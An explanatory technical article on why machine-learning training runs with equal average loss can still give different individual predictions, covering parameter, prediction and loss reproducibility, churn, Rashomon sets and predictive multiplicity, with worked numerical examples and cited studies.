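# Parameter reproducibility and prediction reproducibility in machine learning: why equal loss does not guarantee equal predictions

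## What does it mean for two training runs to give the same model?

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning inputs into predictions, such as a photograph into the name of an animal or a blood test into the probability of a disease. A training procedure fits the rule to examples, and a training run is one execution of that procedure, from its starting values to a finished model. Most procedures begin from random numbers and work through the examples in random order, so a second run on the same data may produce a model that answers some cases differently, even though it usually scores about as well on average. Whether the two count as the same model depends on whether one compares the numbers inside them, their predictions, or only their scores.

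The difference matters to a company whose advertising system retrains every day. *Smooth Activations and Reproducibility in Deep Networks* (Shamir, Lin and Coviello, 2020) points out that small differences between runs can grow, because predicted click rates affect which advertisements people see and therefore which data the next model trains on. The difference matters more to a patient whose estimated risk, and with it the recommended treatment, can change with the random numbers used in training. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) describes this problem in models with high overall performance.

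### From random weights to a prediction

Suppose a small classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, estimates the probability that a patient has some disease from two test results, $z_1$ and $z_2$. It has three parameters, the numbers that training adjusts: a weight for each test result, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and a constant $b$. The classifier computes a score, $s = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + b$, and converts it to a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a large positive score comes close to 1. The predictor is the whole function from test results to probability, and changing the parameters generally changes the predictor.

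Suppose the random draw gives starting weights of 0.1 and −0.2, and the constant starts at 0. The first training patient has test results (1, 2) and has the disease. The score is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which gives a probability of 0.43. The loss measures how poor this prediction is, given the true label. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label, which gives a loss of 0.85 here. The procedure then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a method known as gradient descent. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become roughly 0.39 and 0.37, and the constant becomes 0.29. The same patient would now get a probability of 0.81, with a loss of 0.22. The procedure shifts the parameters again for the next patient, and the run stops after many thousands of such steps. A neural network combines many units of this kind in layers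 and may have billions of parameters, but it is trained in broadly the same way.

A large model can reach a low loss on the training patients by memorising them, so developers keep some patients out of training as a held-out test set and compute the average loss on those. They often also report accuracy, which is the share of cases the model labels correctly after a cutoff such as 0.5 turns its probabilities into yes or no.

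The randomness comes from a seed, a number from which the computer generates its sequence of random draws. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so a different seed makes a different run. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual of a widely used training library, a fixed seed produces the same series of random numbers in the same environment if nothing else varies, but it does not guarantee identical results across software releases or between ordinary processors and graphics chips.

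### Parameters, predictions and losses

Suppose two runs of the small classifier, with different seeds, end at slightly different places. Run A finishes with weights 1.0 and 0.5, run B with weights 0.5 and 1.0, and both have a constant of −1.0. A model this simple normally has one best setting, which both runs have approached without reaching; neural networks typically have many settings that fit the training data equally well. Three held-out patients get these predictions:

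| Test results | Disease? | Probability, run A | Probability, run B | Loss, run A | Loss, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | yes | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| (0, 2) | yes | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| (1, 1) | no | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average | | | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

*Reproducibility in Optimization* (Ahn, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a theoretical study of how much repeated runs can differ, distinguishes three standards for comparing two training runs. Here $w$ and $w'$ are the parameters of the two runs, $g_w(z)$ is the prediction on input $z$, and $\ell$ is the loss.

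**Parameter reproducibility** compares the learned parameters of two runs by their squared distance $\|w-w'\|^2$, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding parameters. For runs A and B, this is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Ahn and colleagues use this measure in their theorems, partly because it also applies to optimisation problems that involve no predictions. They measure the distance between the two runs rather than from each run to the best parameters, since there may be more than one best setting. They also require both runs to come within a set tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest attainable loss. Without this condition, a useless procedure that ignored the data and always returned the same parameters would count as perfectly reproducible.

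**Prediction reproducibility** compares the outputs, input by input. One can average the gap over inputs or take the largest gap anywhere:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\,|g_w(z)-g_{w'}(z)| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sup_z\,|g_w(z)-g_{w'}(z)|.$$

Over the three patients, the average gap is 0.15 and the largest is 0.23. The average can be much smaller than the largest gap, because two models may give nearly the same predictions for almost everyone and very different ones for a handful of people. For two models and a yes-or-no label, the prediction difference that Shamir and colleagues measure is exactly the average gap over a set of held-out examples.

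When a model's output leads to a decision, whether two runs agree depends on the decision threshold as well as the probabilities. With a threshold of 0.7, run A flags the first patient and run B flags the second, so they disagree on two patients out of three. With a threshold of 0.4 and the same probabilities, both runs flag every patient and therefore agree. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* proposes two measures for a model retrained many times: how widely a patient's estimated risk varies across the runs, and how often the recommendation flips at a given risk threshold.

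**Loss reproducibility** compares the penalties. In the per-example form that Ahn and colleagues write down, it is again an average or a worst case, now over pairs of an input $z$ and its true label $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)}\,|\ell(g_w(z),y)-\ell(g_{w'}(z),y)| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sup_{(z,y)}\,|\ell(g_w(z),y)-\ell(g_{w'}(z),y)|.$$

For the three patients the average is 0.25 and the maximum 0.38. Identical predictions always produce identical losses, because the loss depends only on the prediction and the label, but different predictions can also produce the same loss. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees and one model forecast 18 while the other forecast 22, the squared error is 4 for both.

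In everyday practice people mostly apply a weaker standard than any of these. They compute each model's average loss and check that the two averages are close. Runs A and B pass perfectly, at 0.66 each. Run A's loss is 0.38 lower than run B's on the first patient and 0.38 higher on the second, so the differences cancel before anyone looks at them. In symbols, with $\ell_w$ short for the loss of model $w$ on one example,

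$$|\mathbb{E}[\ell_w]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_{w'}]| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|\ell_w-\ell_{w'}|.$$

The left side takes the absolute value after combining the differences, so positive and negative differences can cancel, whereas the right side takes the absolute value of each difference first, so every difference counts in full. A small right side therefore guarantees a small left side, but a left side of zero does not by itself limit the right side.

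The averages don't have to match exactly either. An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 test cases has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so developers tend to treat models that differ by a fraction of a point as equal. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that in medicine, small variations in training led to different predictions for individual patients, while overall performance stayed statistically indistinguishable.

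Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) note in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* that earlier studies typically measured only how much accuracy or a similar score varies from seed to seed. They call this the macro level. The micro level concerns whether each test case gets the same answer from every run.

### Ten test cases

Two classifiers answer yes or no on the same ten test cases, and each gets eight right. Classifier A is wrong on cases 9 and 10. Classifier B is also wrong on two cases, but its score doesn't show which two.

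| B is wrong on | Errors in common | Cases where A and B disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | two | none |
| 8 and 9 | one | two (8 and 10) |
| 7 and 8 | none | four (7, 8, 9 and 10) |

When there are only two possible answers, two classifiers that are both wrong on a case have given the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is right. Each classifier makes two errors, so the number of disagreements is four minus twice the number of errors they share. (With three or more possible labels, they can also be wrong in different ways, so one or three disagreements become possible, but never more than four.) In the bottom row, both classifiers have an accuracy of 80%, but four people in ten would get a different answer if the developer had deployed the other one.

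The same arithmetic holds for test sets of any size. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove that the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree, which they call churn, is at most the sum of the two error rates (20% plus 20% in the ten-case example). Churn can also be zero, however inaccurate the models are, so they conclude that one cannot in general infer churn from accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a classifier with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. The two differ on 1% of cases if the successor keeps every correct answer and adds a few more, and on 19% if they have no errors in common.

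Zhou and colleagues illustrate the macro and micro levels with a more extreme example, in which two models are both 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of cases. This is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy, because the two models never make a mistake on the same case. Agreement between real models tends to fall well within the possible range. In their experiments, which fine-tuned a pretrained language model on specific tasks, average agreement between seeds was about 98% on one task and 68% on another.

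### The same data again, or fresh data

Everything so far concerns a second run on the same data with the same code. A different question is what happens when someone collects new data from the same source and trains again. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses reproducibility for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability for consistent results across studies that each gather their own data. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, draw the same line and add two neighbouring terms:

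| | Same analysis | Different analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Same data** | reproducible | robust |
| **Different data** | replicable | generalisable |

Older papers may use "reproduced" and "replicated" with their meanings switched. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, swapped its definitions of the two terms to match usage in other sciences, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. In *Reproducibility in Learning*, Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) study what happens on fresh samples, but they say in a footnote that they regret the title and now call the property replicability.

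Researchers who say they have reproduced a published result usually mean that they obtained figures similar to those in the paper, mostly averages such as accuracy. A result can be reproducible in this sense even if the individual predictions behind it are not. The National Academies set a much stricter standard, expecting near bitwise agreement from a repeated computation in many cases. Neural network training on graphics chips often fails to meet that standard.

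The formal definition of replicability turns the set-up of the two runs around. Data stay fixed and chance varies when one tests a training procedure for reproducibility. Impagliazzo and colleagues instead let the data vary and hold the seed fixed. If $A(S;r)$ is the model that procedure $A$ returns from sample $S$ with seed $r$, then $A$ is replicable when

$$\Pr_{S,S',r}\,[A(S;r)=A(S';r)] \ge 1-\rho$$

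for two independent samples $S$ and $S'$ from the same source, whatever that source is, and a small failure probability $\rho$. The equals sign asks a great deal. No procedure can meet the condition even for learning a simple threshold on a line ("yes" above some value, "no" below it), as Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, recall from earlier work. They therefore study looser versions, and two of these move the comparison from the whole model to its predictions. One asks that any given input receive the same label from both runs with high probability. The other asks that, with high probability, the two models agree on most inputs.

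Hopkins and colleagues also describe a case where none of this would be needed. If the task is to estimate an average, such as the mean height of a population, two estimates that are each within 1 centimetre of the truth are within 2 centimetres of each other. Accurate estimates must be close to each other because there is a single right answer and the error is the distance from it. In classification, accuracy does not guarantee agreement, because two rules with the lowest possible error rate can still disagree on a large part of the inputs.

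## How different can the predictions of two models with equal loss be?

Equal loss limits how much two models' predictions can differ, and the limit depends on which loss the developer measures. Models with the same number of wrong labels can still disagree a lot. If the loss is squared error on predicted probabilities and both models are close to the best achievable loss, their predictions can differ much less, though the models can still reach opposite decisions.

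### Error rates

Suppose two classifiers answer yes or no with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $s$ of the cases. As in the ten-case example, they disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, which is a share of

$$(e_1-s)+(e_2-s)=e_1+e_2-2s.$$

The two classifiers disagree least when they share all the errors of the better one, which gives a disagreement of $|e_1-e_2|$. They disagree most when they share no errors, which gives $e_1+e_2$, the upper bound on churn that Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved. If the two error rates add up to more than 1, the classifiers must share some errors, which lowers the maximum to $2-e_1-e_2$.

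Two classifiers with the same error rate $e$ (up to one half) can disagree on any fraction of cases from 0 to $2e$. At an error rate of 2% the maximum is 4%, but at 30% it is 60%. Equal accuracy tightly limits disagreement only when accuracy is high, and some tasks with serious consequences, such as predicting who will reoffend, don't allow high accuracy.

The limit drops a little for larger groups of models. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, derive the lowest possible agreement among $K$ yes-or-no classifiers, averaged over all pairs and all cases. If $r$ of the classifiers get a case wrong, then $r(K-r)$ pairs disagree on it. Agreement is lowest when the errors spread as evenly as possible over the cases, which gives

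$$\text{average agreement} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\mu(K-\mu)-\delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2},$$

where $\mu$ is $K$ times the average error rate and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\mu$. For two classifiers this reduces to the limit above. At an error rate of 20%, the average pair can disagree on 40% of cases in a group of up to five, because each model can have its own fifth of the cases to be wrong about. A sixth model has to share its errors with the others. The maximum is about 36% for ten models and approaches 32% as the group grows.

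### Squared loss and the average of two models

An error rate ignores how far a prediction was from the label. Squared loss takes the distance into account. Let $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ be two models' numerical predictions for input $x$, and let $y$ be the true label, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each model's mean squared error, MSE, is the average of $(f(x)-y)^2$. The disagreement is now the mean squared difference between the predictions,

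$$D=\mathbb{E}\,[(f_1(x)-f_2(x))^2].$$

A third model helps to connect these quantities: the average $\bar f(x)=\tfrac12(f_1(x)+f_2(x))$, which nobody needs to build. Write $r_1=f_1(x)-y$ and $r_2=f_2(x)-y$ for the two errors on one case. The average model's error is $\tfrac12(r_1+r_2)$, and the gap between the predictions is $r_1-r_2$, because the label cancels. Multiplying out the squares shows that

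$$(r_1-r_2)^2=2r_1^2+2r_2^2-(r_1+r_2)^2.$$

The last term is four times the average model's squared error. Taking the mean over all cases gives the midpoint identity:

$$D=2\,\big(\mathrm{MSE}_1+\mathrm{MSE}_2-2\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{average}}\big).$$

The two temperature forecasts from earlier, 18 and 22 degrees on a day that reached 20, each have a squared error of 4. Their average is correct, so the identity gives 2 × (4 + 4 − 0) = 16, which is the square of the 4-degree gap. If both had forecast 18, their average would also have had a squared error of 4, and the identity would give zero.

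The average model is itself a predictor, so its loss cannot be lower than the lowest loss any predictor could reach. Substituting that lowest loss for $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{average}}$ turns the identity into a bound: $D$ is at most twice the sum of the two excess losses. If both models have the same excess loss $\Delta$, then

$$D\le 4\Delta.$$

The factor of four comes from the triangle inequality. When the true probability of a yes is $p$, a prediction of $q$ has an expected squared loss of $p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$. The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the excess loss, which is the squared distance from the true probability. If two models each have excess loss $\Delta$, each is at a distance $\sqrt{\Delta}$ from the same target, so they are at most $2\sqrt{\Delta}$ apart. Their squared distance is then at most $4\Delta$.

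The bound depends on the excess loss, which developers rarely know. If two models both have a squared loss of 0.20 and the best possible loss is 0.19, $D$ cannot exceed 0.04. If the best possible loss is 0.10, the bound is 0.40. The identity holds for any set of cases, including a subgroup or a shifted population, as long as the losses come from the same cases.

### A small difference that reverses every decision

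Suppose every case has a true probability of 0.5. Model A predicts 0.6 for half of the cases and 0.4 for the other half, and model B does the reverse.

| | Best predictor | Model A | Model B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, first half | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Prediction, second half | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Expected squared loss | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

A prediction of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no, which averages 0.26. A prediction of 0.4 has the same average. Both models therefore have an excess loss of 0.01. Their predictions differ by 0.2 everywhere, so $D$ is 0.04, the maximum the bound allows.

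With a cut-off at 0.5, model A predicts yes for the first half and no for the second, while model B predicts the opposite in every case. If the models predicted 0.501 and 0.499 instead, their excess loss would be one millionth, but they would still disagree on every decision. A tiny excess loss keeps the two models' probabilities close but does not by itself limit how many decisions differ.

The example depends on every case lying exactly at the cut-off. If every true probability is instead at least $m$ away from 0.5, a model on the wrong side of the cut-off is off by at least $m$, so its excess loss on that case is at least $m^2$. When two models decide differently, one of them is on the wrong side, so the share of differing decisions is at most the sum of their excess losses divided by $m^2$. If each model has an excess loss of 0.01 and every true probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8,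 at most 0.02/0.09, or about 22%, of decisions can differ. The share of decisions that can differ therefore depends heavily on how many cases have true probabilities near 0.5.

### When averaging would barely lower the loss

Since the best possible loss is usually unknown, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, compare the two models with their average instead. According to the midpoint identity, averaging their predictions lowers the loss by exactly $D/4$ relative to the mean of their separate losses. So if a developer can show that averaging would not lower the loss much, the two models must nearly agree, even if both are inaccurate.

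The argument is simplest for a class of models that contains the average of any two of its members, such as linear models. The average's loss cannot be lower than that of the best model in the class, so $D$ is at most twice the sum of the two models' excess losses over that best model. This bound holds even if the class fits the task poorly. Eaton and colleagues analyse models trained on independent samples from the same source, but the identity also applies to two runs on the same data.

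Their first application is stacking, a method that trains $k$ base models and then fits a linear regression to combine their predictions. Suppose two teams each draw their own $k$ base models from the same random training process and combine them as well as possible. Let $R_k$ be the expected squared loss of a stack of $k$ models. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[D]\le 4\,(R_k-R_{2k}).$$

The bound follows from pooling the base models of both teams. The average of the two stacks is one possible combination of these $2k$ models, so the best combination is at least as good. Each team's collection is a random half of the pool. The difference between the loss of a half and the loss of the whole, $R_k-R_{2k}$, therefore limits how much averaging the stacks could reduce the loss. Eaton and colleagues also construct cases in which the disagreement comes arbitrarily close to the bound, so no factor smaller than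 four would work in general.

Agreement of this kind doesn't imply accuracy. Suppose nearly all base models are useless and one in a million predicts perfectly. Two stacks of ten models each will almost certainly both have a high loss. Doubling their size to twenty would hardly reduce that loss, so the two stacks must nearly agree. The loss drops sharply only when the stacks approach a million models. At that size, one stack may contain a perfect model while the other doesn't, and their predictions can differ substantially.

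Neural networks need an extra step, because the average of two networks with $n$ internal units is not generally another network with $n$ units. It is, however, a network with $2n$ units: place the two side by side, feed both the same input, and let the output be half of one plus half of the other. If $R(n)$ is the lowest loss that any network with $n$ units can reach, and both trained models are within $\varepsilon$ of it, then

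$$D\le 4\,\big(R(n)-R(2n)+\varepsilon\big).$$

The same reasoning applies to regression trees, which make predictions by comparing inputs with a series of thresholds. Given two trees, attaching a copy of the second to every endpoint of the first gives a tree of twice the depth that can output the average of their predictions. For gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding small successive corrections, the bound on disagreement shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps, apart from errors in choosing each correction.

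The bound in these proofs depends only on the functions the networks compute, so predictions can be reproducible even when parameters are not. Two networks that satisfy the bound must make predictions that are close on average, even if their weights are far apart or they have different architectures, with no natural way to match one network's weights to the other's.

A small bound on $D$ can still allow sizeable differences between predictions. Suppose the best network of a certain size has a loss of 0.200, doubling the size lowers the best loss to 0.195, and both training runs end within 0.001 of 0.200. The bound on $D$ is then 4 × 0.006 = 0.024, which allows a typical difference of about 15 percentage points between the two models' predicted probabilities.

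Eaton and colleagues also show that the loss curve must flatten at some network size. If the loss starts no higher than 1 and cannot go below 0, repeatedly doubling the network can reduce it by $\alpha$ or more at most $1/\alpha$ times. So at some size up to $2^{1/\alpha}$, doubling the network must reduce the loss by no more than $\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.01$, that size could be as large as $2^{100}$ units, which is far too large to build. They expect real curves to flatten much sooner and cite studies in which the part of the loss that size can remove shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ typically between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. Apart from the training error $\varepsilon$, the bound then shrinks at the same rate. Halving that part takes a network four times as large when $\gamma$ is 0.5, but about a million times as large when $\gamma$ is 0.05.

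The result for networks also assumes that each training run comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss that any network with $n$ units could reach, however those units are arranged. This is a strong assumption because ordinary training fixes one arrangement and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which does not guarantee a loss near that optimum. Eaton and colleagues suggest training models of increasing size and choosing one where the held-out loss has levelled off. But the losses achieved in training may be well above the lowest possible ones. If training makes poor use of the larger networks, the held-out loss can level off while two runs still make different predictions.

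The midpoint argument extends beyond squared loss to any loss that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount $\mu$ as the prediction changes, a property known as strong convexity. The bound becomes

$$D\le \frac{4}{\mu}\,\big(L_1+L_2-2L_{\text{average}}\big),$$

where $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_{\text{average}}$ are the losses of the two models and their average. Squared loss has $\mu=2$, which recovers the earlier formula as an upper limit. The logarithmic loss of a yes-or-no classifier, seen as a function of the predicted probability, has $\mu=1$. Two classifiers with an equally small excess logarithmic loss must therefore also assign similar probabilities on average. Error rates lack this curvature, so the argument does not carry over to them.

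### Rashomon sets, ambiguity and discrepancy

Two runs are only a small sample of the models a developer might have ended up with. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a reference model $h_0$:

$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{h: L(h)\le L(h_0)+\epsilon\}.$$

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which several witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Singh and Castillo use the best model of the chosen kind as the reference, whereas Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, allow any model that performs satisfactorily. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models in the set give conflicting predictions for the same input.

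Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) introduced two measures of it. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one model in the set contradicts the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model contradicts it. For $n$ cases, the formulas differ only in the order of averaging and taking the maximum:

$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in\mathcal R}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)],\qquad \text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in\mathcal R}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)].$$

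The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy measures how many people's predictions could change if a developer switched to one other model, while ambiguity counts everyone whose prediction depends on the choice of model.

Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. Suppose the reference model gets cases 1 to 8 right and cases 9 and 10 wrong. Eight competitors each get case 9 right, but the first gets case 1 wrong, the second gets case 2 wrong, and so on. All nine models are 80% accurate. Each competitor differs from the reference on two cases, so the discrepancy is 20%. But every case except the tenth gets a different answer from at least one competitor, so the ambiguity is 90%.

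Marx and colleagues applied the measures to recidivism data, including ProPublica's records on COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts. For linear classifiers, they computed both measures exactly with integer programming, a method for finding the best solution when some quantities must be whole numbers. One competing model was 1% less accurate than the best model but gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, the prediction depended on which model within that 1% margin was chosen. These are worst cases from a deliberate search, so two ordinary training runs may well differ less.

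Comparing labels can also exaggerate a conflict, since a tiny change in probability can cross a cut-off. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore compares risk estimates directly. With a loss tolerance of 1% and a conflict threshold of 20 percentage points, discrepancy was 5.4% on COMPAS arrest data, 3.6% on mammography data and 1.2% on sleep apnoea data. The apnoea data had the lowest discrepancy but the highest ambiguity. The results also changed considerably depending on whether a good model was defined by its loss, by how well it ranked cases by risk, or by how closely its probabilities matched observed frequencies.

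In their study of recidivism prediction in Catalonia, Singh and Castillo found much less conflict than the theoretical maximum. They collected 78 simple scoring rules with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released from prison in 2019. Two randomly chosen rules gave the same answer for a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. The rules varied widely in the points they assigned to individual risk factors, so models with quite different parameters often made the same predictions. The conflicts were concentrated among people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

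Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements may have reduced the conflict. No rule could lower a person's risk score because of an adverse factor, and every rule had to have similar error rates across demographic groups. Earlier studies that reported more conflict had restricted only the loss. Averaging several models does not always stabilize predictions for borderline cases. Banerjee and colleagues point out that two small ensembles from the same Rashomon set can still place the same case on opposite sides of the cut-off.

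### How data and training randomness change the amount of conflict

Choices made before training can also affect how much good models disagree. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) studied versions of a dataset that differ in only a few entries, for example because developers filled in missing values differently. On an income prediction task, changing the method of filling in missing values moved predictive multiplicity from 14% to 24%. For up to a tenth of the population, this choice determined whether the good models gave conflicting predictions.

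Ganesh and colleagues also found that greater overlap between the two classes, which makes cases harder to tell apart, led to less conflict. Earlier studies found the opposite because they used a different rule for which models are good enough. Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 15%, and the developer accepts any model with an error rate up to 20%. If a change in the data raises the lowest achievable rate to 18%, fewer models stay under the fixed limit, and those that do can conflict less. The earlier studies compared different tasks and set a separate limit for each, so the limit rose with the difficulty. Ganesh and colleagues argue that a fixed limit makes more sense when the task stays the same and only the data preparation changes.

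The squared-loss bound behaves similarly. With a fixed limit on the loss, a higher unavoidable loss allows less excess loss, so the maximum $D$ shrinks. If the limit rises by the same amount as the unavoidable loss, the maximum stays the same, but a noisier task may place more cases near the cut-off, where small differences flip decisions. The proof by Ganesh and colleagues covers datasets that differ in a single example, and it assumes that one version of that example is at least as hard as the other for all good models. For larger changes, they offer a conjecture that their experiments support.

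Randomness in training also affects predictions, even when the data is fixed. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained four pools of 100 neural networks. In each of the first three, only one source of randomness varied: the starting weights, the order of the examples, or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). In the fourth, all three varied. They kept the models whose accuracy was within 0.1 to 3 percentage points of the pool's best, depending on the tolerance used, and measured ambiguity as the share of test cases on which any two of these models disagreed.

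On three tabular datasets, different starting weights tended to produce the smallest Rashomon sets but the most disagreement among their models. The sets were smaller because accuracy varied more from run to run, so fewer models came close to the best. Different data orders and dropout patterns generally gave larger sets whose models agreed more. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their predictions conflict. Varying all three sources gave results close to those for starting weights alone.

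On images, ambiguity depended more on the task than on the source of randomness. It reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and mostly stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Average accuracy was about 86% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on Fashion-MNIST. Two models that each have a 14% error rate can disagree on at most 28% of cases, but ambiguity can be higher because a case counts as ambiguous if just one model among as many as 100 dissents. Most of the increase in ambiguity came at small tolerances. On CIFAR-10, it levelled off at moderate tolerances, and admitting further models added little new conflict.

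## Do equal parameters guarantee equal predictions, and are they needed?

In exact arithmetic, two models with the same parameters make the same prediction on every input. But computers round their sums, and a large language model can give different answers from the same parameters. Close parameters guarantee close predictions only if predictions change slowly as the parameters change. Equal parameters aren't necessary for equal predictions, because very different parameters can define the same function.

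Ahn and colleagues nevertheless built their theory on parameters, and give four reasons. In general optimisation there may be no predictions, so the solution itself is the natural thing to compare. In many machine-learning applications, close parameters imply close predictions. Developers often care about several measures at once, such as performance on parts of the population or on test data that differ from the training data, and close parameters give some assurance on all of them. Finally, Shamir and colleagues and others had observed that runs with nearly the same loss can give very different predictions.

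The argument from general optimisation is sound for problems such as planning delivery routes, where people want to know whether the plan itself changes when the program runs again. It is weaker for a classifier, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that in practice people may only care whether predictions are reproducible. The observation about equal losses is a good reason to compare more than the loss, but comparing predictions directly would address it just as well. The other two arguments depend on how closely predictions follow parameters.

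### When close parameters give close predictions

A predictor is Lipschitz in its parameters if some constant $L$ limits how fast its output can change:

$$|g_w(z)-g_{w'}(z)|\le L\,\|w-w'\|.$$

For the small disease classifier, the constant depends on the patient. Changing the parameters from $w$ to $w'$ changes the score by at most $\|w-w'\|\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2+1}$, and the curve that converts scores to probabilities has a slope of at most one quarter. The parameters from runs A and B ended 0.71 apart. For the patient with test results (2, 0), the square root is 2.24, so the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.71 × 2.24 / 4, or about 0.40. The actual difference was 0.23. For the patient with results (1, 1), the limit is 0.31, and the two runs gave exactly the same probability.

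The bound on the difference between two runs' predictions grows with the size of the inputs, so close parameters guarantee less when shifted test data contains larger inputs. Suppose each test result is recorded as a deviation from an average, and a patient has results (10, −10), far from anything in the training data. Run A gives this patient a probability of 0.98 and run B gives 0.002. The parameters are as close as before, but the bound is now uninformative because it exceeds 1, the most that two probabilities can differ.

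If one modest constant holds for every input the model will receive, close parameters give close predictions in every subgroup and on every test set. Any average loss that varies smoothly with the predictions is then close too, although accuracy can still differ sharply when many cases lie near the cut-off. A small value of $\sup_z|g_w(z)-g_{w'}(z)|$ gives the same protection, however far apart the parameters are. A small average gap protects less, because an average gap of 0.01 over the whole population allows an average gap of 0.5 within a group that makes up 2% of it. Comparing parameters is practical because a developer can do it without knowing where the model will be used, and Ahn and colleagues call parameters a reasonable first approximation for that reason.

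### How far apart two runs can end

Their theorems cover convex problems, in which the loss has no separate valleys: on a straight line between any two settings of the parameters, the loss never rises above a straight line drawn between its values at the ends. Linear and logistic regression are convex, whereas neural networks generally are not. The measure, called the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-deviation, is the squared distance between the results of two runs on the worst function $f$ in a class $\mathcal F$:

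$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|w_f-w'_f\|^2.$$

As before, both runs must come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss, and $\delta$ is the size of the errors that make them differ. Ahn and colleagues consider three kinds of error. The first comes from computing the gradient (the direction and steepness of the loss) on a random batch of examples, which gives errors that average to zero. The second is rounding error in the gradient, which can be in the same direction every time. The third is a difference in starting points, which can each be up to $\delta$ from a common reference point. For the last two kinds, the measure uses the largest difference between any two runs instead of the average difference.

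The table gives the deviation after $T$ steps, leaving out constant factors; $c$ is a positive constant.

| Loss function | Random gradient errors | Rounding errors | Different starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | $\delta^2/(T\varepsilon^2)$ | $\delta^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $\delta^2$ |
| Smooth, strongly convex | $\min(\delta^2/T,\;\varepsilon)$ | $\min(\delta^2,\;\varepsilon)$ | $\min(e^{-cT}\delta^2,\;\varepsilon)$ |
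| Non-smooth | $1/(T\varepsilon^2)$ | $1/(T\varepsilon^2)+\delta^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/(T\varepsilon^2)+\delta^2$ |
| Non-smooth, strongly convex | $\min(1/T,\;\varepsilon)$ | $\min(1/T+\delta^2,\;\varepsilon)$ | $\min(1/T,\;\varepsilon)$ |

No method that builds its steps from gradients in the usual way can beat these rates, and gradient descent with small steps achieves them. In a smooth problem the gradient changes gradually, so an initial gap between two runs doesn't grow. Random errors average out over more steps, but rounding errors don't, which is why the entry for rounding errors doesn't include $T$. A strongly convex loss has a single best parameter setting, and a run within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss must be within a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of that setting. The squared distance between two such runs is therefore at most of order $\varepsilon$, by the same triangle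 inequality argument that limited $D$ for squared loss.

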